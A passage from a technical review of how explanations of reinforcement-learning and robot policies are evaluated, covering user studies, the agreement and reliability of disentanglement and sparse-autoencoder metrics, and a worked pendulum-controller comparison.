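Another task is to choose the better of two agents. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Septon and colleagues that used agents with reward functions ranging from sensible to irrational. Participants saw two of these agents and picked the one they thought was better. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people compare videos of two robot policies attempting the same task, but they see no explanations, so their choices measure how well the robots perform. Testing an explanation this way requires comparing people's choices with and without it.

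An explanation also can't contain the answer to the question used to test it. If people are asked to predict the policy's next action, for example, the explanation can't name that action. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since some answers are easy to guess.

User ratings are still worth collecting because people may not adopt a tool they dislike. Comparing users' confidence with their accuracy can also reveal explanations that leave them sure of a wrong answer. Those users may be worse off than people who never saw the explanation.

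### Predicting the next action

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict the actions of an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The explanations are based on a graph of causes and effects that someone must draw in advance. If a user asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks, the explanation is that more depots help the agent reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

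The 120 participants, split evenly into four groups, watched five clips, asked for explanations if their group was offered them, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. Participants averaged 10.90 out of 16 with causal explanations and 8.53 with none (p = 0.006). Those given simpler explanations, which named the variables an action was likely to increase, averaged 8.97.

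This scoring is odd because someone who answered "I don't know" every time would get 8 points, nearly as many as the group without explanations. But when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for that answer, the averages hardly changed (10.90 with causal explanations and 8.47 without). The group with causal explanations therefore made about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight, on average.

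Participants did not clearly notice the improvement. Those with causal explanations gave higher ratings for sufficient detail, but their ratings of trust and of how well they understood the agent were not significantly higher than the other groups'.

The advantage was weaker in a follow-up with 90 participants, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It added explanations that also name a later action which the current one makes possible, such as training a marine to enable an attack. The shares of correct answers were:

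| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | With a later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

In t-tests, the new explanations differed significantly from no explanation in all three scenarios, but the original causal explanations did not in any of them (p = 0.056, 0.169 and 0.537). Knowing the agent's plans was especially useful in the building scenario, because participants chose their own next action to support the agent.

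*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect on an easier task. The 81 participants predicted whether an agent in a grid world would go up or down to reach its goal. Among those given explanations that described one route as passing near dangerous blue obstacles, 85.7 percent (18 of 21) got both test questions right, compared with 55 percent of those given no explanation. Among those given a comparison of the two routes' expected rewards, 66.7 percent (14 of 21) got both right, which was not significantly different from the result with the obstacle explanations. The obstacle explanations also told participants which objects were dangerous, the main fact they needed, so the test may measure whether people can apply that fact more than whether they understand the policy.

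*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tested eight people who had played strategy games for more than 1,000 hours on average. They predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS, once with a graph showing how the numbers of different units affect each other and once with Shapley-based importance scores. All eight predictions were right with the graph, and four were right with the scores. If each person answered one question per condition, four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

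Most ratings of the graphs were above 4 out of 5. But two unit types that each reduced the other confused one expert until the experimenter helped. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too small for firm statistical comparisons.

### Recognising what the agent wants

An agent can take the same next action under several different goals, so other experiments ask participants about its preferences. In Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, three simulated cars had learned different preferences among lane changes, high speed and the right-hand lane. Participants watched each car in four situations and judged which of two things it preferred.

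The paper's method, COViz, shows what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action and then followed its policy for seven more steps. The main alternative was reward bars, which break the car's expected reward into the three components. The first study assigned 115 people, after exclusions, to one type of explanation each. In the second, 49 people saw three types:

| Explanation | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 1 | Satisfaction out of 7, study 2 |
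|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected videos only | 31% | – | 5.40 | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

The combination worked best in both studies. In the second study, however, 53 percent of participants ranked it last and 57 percent ranked COViz first, although COViz had the lowest accuracy. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination overloaded people. In the first study, the group with the worst accuracy was the most satisfied, though none of the differences in satisfaction were significant.

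The COViz paper also states that COViz and the reward bars each beat random guessing. This holds only if the questions offered a third answer, such as "both equally". With only two answers, as in the paper's printed example, random guessing would get 50 percent right.

Towers and colleagues tested more people and more kinds of explanation. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions about which goal an agent had, four for each type of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

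| Explanation | Correct | Rated understanding out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People gave the sentence and the video nearly the same rating for understanding, although the video led to almost twice as many correct answers. The reward forecast had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. Most of its improvement over guessing came from the agent that tried to die. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign alone.

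Participants were also overconfident. They felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, but 38 percent of those were right, compared with 31 percent of the rest. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

The video may have worked simply because it shows the agent playing, and people may learn as much from watching any ordinary rollout. Towers and colleagues did not compare the two, so the experiment doesn't show that their method of choosing videos adds anything.

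Ratings and performance sometimes agree. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' explanations had the best accuracy and the best average ratings on everything except trust. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations of how several agents divide their tasks improved people's answers as well as their ratings. But a researcher who collects only ratings can't tell whether they agree with performance.

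### Finding faults and working as a team

The Ms. Pac-Man agent that tried to die is a rough stand-in for a faulty policy. Participants recognised its goal 45 percent of the time with the video, but their most common answer with the saliency map was that the agent was eating dots. Someone using that map to look for a fault could easily have concluded that the agent was playing normally.

Recognising a strange goal is easier than finding a fault, because the participants chose from a list that included the right answer. An engineer has no such list and must also work out what to change. None of these experiments asked people to repair a policy. Engineers did repair a fighting-game bug that they found with importance scores, but this is a single case with no comparison group.

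*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) was designed to test whether a robot policy's own predicted video helps people spot a coming manipulation error. The researchers later replaced the planned human annotators with two vision-language models. The models' labels gave no measurable benefit, but they were too unreliable to show whether the videos contain useful information.

Explanations may also fail to help a team. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced gamers played alongside an agent. The average score was 125 without explanations and 114 with them (p = 0.136). Only 24 people received explanations, and the data are compatible with an effect from about 26 points worse to 4 points better. Scores rose more from session to session with explanations (9.3 points) than without (4.6 points), but this difference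 was not significant either. Explanations came as text or audio, and one format weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent.

### What makes a rule slow to use

Measures such as program size and the number of conditions in a neuron's rules are based on the assumption that bigger explanations are harder for people to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For instance, one rule listed the foods suited to an alien that was either calm or nodding in sunny weather.

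Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing an input would affect whether it was right. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. They estimated how much each kind of complexity added to the time for a correct answer:

| Addition to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
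| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. Each one added about as much time as five or six extra lines, and this effect was statistically clear in both domains. According to the published p-values, the effects of lines and terms were clear only for medicines, although the paper's text lists recipes instead. Repetition had no clear effect in either domain.

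People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used a concept with its own name and definition than when they spelled out its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants took longer when an explanation was difficult. Participants rated the explanations that took them longer as harder to use, but online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so ratings may match response time less closely when people aren't paid by the task.

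The result supports counting new concepts separately from length when scoring a controller's rules. The number of seconds will probably differ, though, because the alien rules used everyday words, while a controller's rules often compare measurements with thresholds. Some variables, such as F13 in the Ms. Pac-Man tree, have no definition to look up.

Each question about the aliens also stood alone, so the study did not test sequences of steps. A reader following a controller through a swing-up has to get many steps right in a row, and small errors add up, as they do for a distilled copy. Lage and colleagues leave it to future work to connect their tasks with finding errors or deciding when to trust a model.

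### From game players to robot engineers

Most of these experiments are too small to detect moderate effects. If each person answers one question, a study needs about 90 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 70 percent correct. Amitai and colleagues had about 30 people per group in their first study, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues had about 20, though participants in both answered more than one question. A non-significant difference between two explanations in such a small study doesn't show that they are equally good.

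The tasks also give participants a few named actions or goals to choose from. A robot arm outputs several continuous numbers many times a second, which people could not realistically predict and would gain little from predicting. It would make more sense to ask participants whether the next grasp will succeed, which object the arm will reach for, or what change to the scene would make the arm fail.

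Most participants were online workers without technical training, which suits research on explanations for the public. Their expectations about familiar objects can still distort the results, so *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) replaces objects such as mud with coloured shapes before asking people to predict a robot's actions. Preventing engineers from using their prior knowledge would make the test less realistic, because they need to combine an explanation with what they know about the robot.

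Asking users what they want may not narrow the choice of explanation much. In the online study from *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants generally rated every type of information they were asked about as useful for deciding whether to use a robot.

A more relevant experiment would give robot engineers policies with known faults, such as a driving policy that follows the car in front when it should follow the lane. For comparison, engineers working without the explanation should have what they already use, including logs, videos and the chance to run their own tests. Researchers would record whether the engineers find the cause, how long they take, how confident they are, and how often the repaired policy succeeds in situations the engineers didn't see during the repair. Some policies should have no planted fault, to test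 whether the explanation leads engineers to report faults that don't exist. Few laboratories can recruit 180 robot engineers, so each engineer would need to examine several policies, half with the explanation and half without.

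## Do the metrics agree, and how can a metric be tested?

Experiments with engineers cost too much to repeat for every new policy, so researchers will keep using cheaper scores instead. The table compares the main families of metric.

| Family | What it scores | Access needed | What counts as right | Checked against | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of a copy | A tree, formula or program that imitates the policy | The policy's actions in chosen states | The policy's own action | The copy's return; agreement between unrelated policies | High agreement can hide the one mistake that ruins a rollout |
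| Size and running time | The same copies | The copy's code | No right answer; researchers assume smaller is better | Verification time; response times for rules about imaginary aliens | Ignores whether the variables mean anything |
| Neuron scores | Single neurons in a small layer | Activations and the true state | Paths of trees fitted to the neurons | The size of the same trees | Each network gets its own answer key |
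| Importance scores | Input variables, pixels or moments | The policy's outputs, sometimes its gradients | A change in action or return when the marked parts change | Colour changes and moved objects in Atari games | Masking can create impossible inputs |
| Probes | Activations | Activations and labels | The concept that researchers chose | Raw observations; interventions | The policy may not use what a probe can read |
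| Learned rules | Recorded behaviour | States, actions and a list of predicates | The policy's own action | Scrambled predicates | A missing predicate looks like a property of the policy |
| Sparse features | Directions in a layer | Activations from many rollouts | The original activation, or a named concept | Random directions; an untrained network; success rate | Good reconstruction can lose what the robot needs |
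| Interventions | The link from an activation to behaviour | Control of the network during rollouts | The predicted change in behaviour | Random edits of similar size | Large edits create unnatural activations |
| Tests with people | An explanation in use | Participants | The policy's real action or goal | A group without explanations | Small samples and questions that people can guess |

Researchers have applied some of these families of metrics to the same policies. Kohler and colleagues measured size, running time and return for one collection of copies. The Sokoban studies combined probes with interventions, and Wang and colleagues compared neuron scores with tree size. Jin and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues both combined sparse features with closed-loop edits on OpenVLA and π0.5.

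Nobody appears to have computed neuron scores and sparse-feature scores for the same policy, or to have tested whether people predict a policy better when its neuron scores are high. Studies of distilled trees, neuron scores, movement phases and critical moments have all used HalfCheetah, but with different trained policies, so their results can't show whether the scores would agree.

### Agreement among disentanglement scores

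The largest study of agreement concerns image models. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 networks that compress an image into ten numbers. They used six training methods at six strengths, with 50 random seeds per combination, on seven datasets with known factors such as shape and position. They computed six disentanglement scores for every network.

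The five scores other than modularity ranked the networks similarly, with strong agreement on three datasets and mild agreement on the other four. The mutual information gap agreed especially well with a score that measures whether each number helps to predict only one factor. Wang and colleagues adapted modularity, the gap and other scores for policies, and modularity was also the least robust there.

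A moderate correlation may be of little help to someone who has to choose a method. Locatello and colleagues picked the best method and strength by one score, trained it with a new seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen network. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

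When both the score and the dataset changed, the careful choice was hardly better than a random one.

They also proved that the right factors can't be identified from data alone. Suppose two independent quantities, a and b, both follow the standard bell curve. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, so we can't tell which pair is the real one without an outside assumption, however much data we have. For policies, Wang and colleagues supply that assumption when they choose the state variables and let each branch of a tree test only one of them.

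Agreement also depends on which models are compared. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that the scores began to rank methods differently once the comparison included high-dimensional representations. Comparisons between a ten-neuron layer and the 128 neurons of a transformer therefore call for caution.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that agreement between metrics also depends on how much the SAEs differ when they are trained on a language model. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for SAEs that differed a lot and 0.08 for variants of one design. Researchers usually compare close variants, where the metrics agree least.

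### Models whose explanation is known

Metrics that agree perfectly could still share an error. A more direct test is to apply them to a model that people already understand. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) reports such a test on images, using decision trees, whose paths show exactly which pixels they used.

They trained one tree on each of two sets of 52,000 synthetic images. The images contained circles, squares and crosses, on a black background in one set and on photographed textures in the other. The trees predicted a number computed from how many of each shape an image contained. The explanation for an image marked the pixels that the tree had tested on its way to the answer. Four fidelity metrics then scored these explanations by changing pixels and observing the output:

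| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

According to the paper's abstract, the best metric is about 30 percent away from a perfect score. In the published averages, it is 21 percent away on black backgrounds and 51 percent on textured ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use.

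Part of the shortfall may come from the answer key. It lists the right pixels, but the researchers weighted each one by how well its test had separated the training data. Changing a heavily weighted pixel may not change the prediction for a particular image, and a sound metric would then disagree with the key. Region Perturbation also averages how far the output falls, which depends on the output's scale, so it's unclear why a perfect explanation should score exactly 1.

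The key is a less likely cause of Faithfulness Correlation's collapse on textured backgrounds. The researchers attribute the collapse to altered images that look unlike anything in the training data. A black patch is normal on a black background but unusual on a textured one. Masking the cosine in a pendulum policy's input similarly produces an input unlike those the policy was trained on.

This experiment did not include controllers, and nobody appears to have repeated it with one. Doing so would be easy, since a decision tree distilled from a pendulum controller also shows which variables it tested. The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether the answer key should record sensitivity or contribution, because the correct answers differ even for a two-variable linear controller.

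Researchers can test SAEs in a similar way on artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE one feature per direction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones.

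The exact percentages may not carry over to robots, because nobody knows how many quantities a layer of a robot's policy represents. The bias towards common directions is still a concern for rare events such as a failed grasp.

Chanin tested the metrics on artificial activations. He included a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, that any sound metric should rank first. One metric, Spurious Correlation Removal, ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few features identify a concept, tracked true quality much better, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But its accuracy on single true features exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, so it could barely distinguish between the good ones. Similarly, *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concludes that existing disentanglement scores don't reliably rate disentangled representations high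 and entangled ones low.

### Networks that should score badly

A metric meant to detect learned structure should give an untrained network a low score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, and the score measured how well a language model could use that description to pick out the words that activate the feature. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks scored about the same.

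The likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still passes on which word it received, so a feature can fire on a single word, which makes it very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that the range of words a feature responds to did separate the networks. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random ones they still responded to only one or a few. The description score also worked better on small models, and they cite earlier chess work where SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

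Korznikov and colleagues followed up by randomising the SAE while keeping the trained language model. Their most competitive randomised SAE started with random feature directions, and training could change each direction only by a limited amount. It scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72.

That baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of almost 0 with any concept, but the permitted movement can raise this to 0.6. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the edit score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In a different type of SAE, variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Only the probing score stayed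 nearly the same. So some metrics do respond to learning, and the researchers present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

Another method passed the random-network test more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaning in a language model's raw coordinates without training an SAE. It scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of them.

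For robots, the result depends on the naming rule as well as the SAE. Ahmed and colleagues' strict rule gave no lasting names on an untrained copy of OpenVLA. Camera images have structure too, so other rules might well fail this test.

Neuron scores need the same control, which Wang and colleagues don't appear to have run. The formulas don't force an untrained network's score towards zero, because its strategies would come from its own trees. If random pendulum networks had gaps of about 0.3, the published 0.365 for the neural circuit policy would be weak evidence of what training had produced.

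### Seeds, settings and predictions

A score should also stay the same when nothing important has changed. In the image study by Locatello and colleagues, the training method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent came from the random seed, so comparing one network per method could easily rank the wrong method first.

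Measurement can also add noise. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE. A difference between two single runs had to exceed 0.012 to be reliable for one version of sparse probing, and 0.083 for one version of Targeted Probe Perturbation, even though that version's average score was only 0.094. Some versions of Targeted Probe Perturbation also gave lower scores as the SAE received more training, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

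Similar scores across training runs don't show that an SAE has learned the same features. Jin and colleagues report that variance explained and success under reconstruction hardly changed when they retrained their SAEs with different seeds. But Chanin cites a study of language models in which only about 30 percent of features reappeared in a second training run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. An engineer who retrains an SAE may have to find and name its features again.

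Finally, a useful metric should predict something that it doesn't measure directly. Several metrics fail this test. Variance explained did not predict whether a robot would still succeed with reconstructed activations. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that networks with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer examples to learn a new task. Saliency scores passed this test in the experiment with recoloured Atari bricks, where they predicted which agents would fail.

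In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, and SAEs as not reproducible. Their judgments are brief and based mostly on language-model research, so they don't establish how well these methods meet the standards when applied to robots.

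### Two pendulum controllers, four purposes

Even sound metrics can disagree because they measure different things. For example, two neural networks, A and B, might both balance a pendulum by always pushing at full strength, either left or right. An engineer distils each network into a decision tree and records 200 steps. The strategy is swinging in half of the steps and balancing in the other half, so its entropy is 1 bit.

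| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 7 | 31 |
| Steps on which tree and network agree | 170 (85%) | 196 (98%) |
| Best neuron's information about the strategy | 0.8 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Second neuron's information | 0.3 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Mutual information gap | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A ranks first on size and the gap, and B ranks first on fidelity. These rankings are consistent because B represents its strategy in two neurons, which lowers the gap but doesn't make its actions harder to copy.

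Which controller is better depends on the purpose. If the engineer wants to check that the rod never exceeds some speed, they can deploy a tree in place of the network. The relevant scores are then the tree's return and verification time, not its fidelity to the network. A's tree will probably be faster to verify, but that doesn't help if it can't keep the rod up.

B's tree is the better starting point for debugging the network, unless the failure is among the four steps where the tree is wrong. The engineer then has to test the suspected cause with an intervention and measure the return of the repaired policy.

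Monitoring has different requirements. An alarm that reports when the controller stops balancing needs a neuron with a lot of information about the strategy. It doesn't matter whether a second neuron has nearly as much, so B's best neuron is the better choice even though the gap favours A. The neuron doesn't have to influence the torque either. The alarm should be judged by its precision, recall and false alarm rate on new rollouts.

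A monitor that also diagnoses failures needs a further test, because a good failure-detection score doesn't show that its diagnoses are correct. For example, when a gripper closes too early, MIND can report that the feature for "gripper closing next" was on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" was off. Ahmed and colleagues would read this as a decision to close too soon rather than a misjudgement of where the bowl was.

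For explaining the controller to a user, A's tree has the advantage of being smaller, and B's has the advantage of higher fidelity. Suppose users apply A's tree correctly 95 percent of the time and B's 80 percent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated to the trees' errors. They would then predict A's push correctly in 81.5 percent of cases and B's in 78.8 percent. If they could apply B's tree correctly 90 percent of the time, they would predict B's push correctly in 88.4 percent of cases, and B would be ahead. Only a test with people can show how accurately they apply each tree, and satisfaction ratings can't replace that test.

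### One benchmark, several numbers

Most of the missing comparisons would be possible if researchers shared their policies. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 trained networks and their code so others could test new scores on the same models. Xiong and colleagues similarly released stored policies and recordings for six games for testing importance scores.

A shared benchmark for control policies could start with a pendulum, a walking robot and one VLA model. Each would need policies trained from several seeds, an untrained copy and some policies with planted faults. The pendulum could also have a hand-written controller whose correct explanation is known. Researchers would run every applicable metric on all of them, including human tests on at least a few. Xiong and colleagues left out human tests because of the cost, because results vary with the testers' skill, and because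 people may prefer explanations that are simple and persuasive. A benchmark should still include human tests, designed carefully with these problems in mind.

A benchmark can also lead researchers to rely on flawed metrics. Chanin found that two metrics in the standard SAE benchmark suite failed basic checks, after researchers had already been using their scores to choose designs. The benchmark's metrics should therefore be tested on the untrained and hand-written policies before they are used to rank anything else.

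An evaluation should not combine the results into a single number, because the ranking can depend on how each metric is scaled. Suppose someone scores the pendulum trees' size as 1 minus the number of nodes divided by 100, which gives A 0.93 and B 0.69, and averages this with fidelity and the gap. A then scores higher, 0.76 to 0.62. Now suppose that unrelated pendulum policies already agree on 80 percent of steps, so fidelity is rescaled to count 80 percent as 0 and 100 percent as 1. A's fidelity becomes 0.25 and B's 0.90, and B scores higher, 0.60 to 0.56, although neither controller has changed. An engineer also couldn't use either average to decide which neuron to connect to an alarm.
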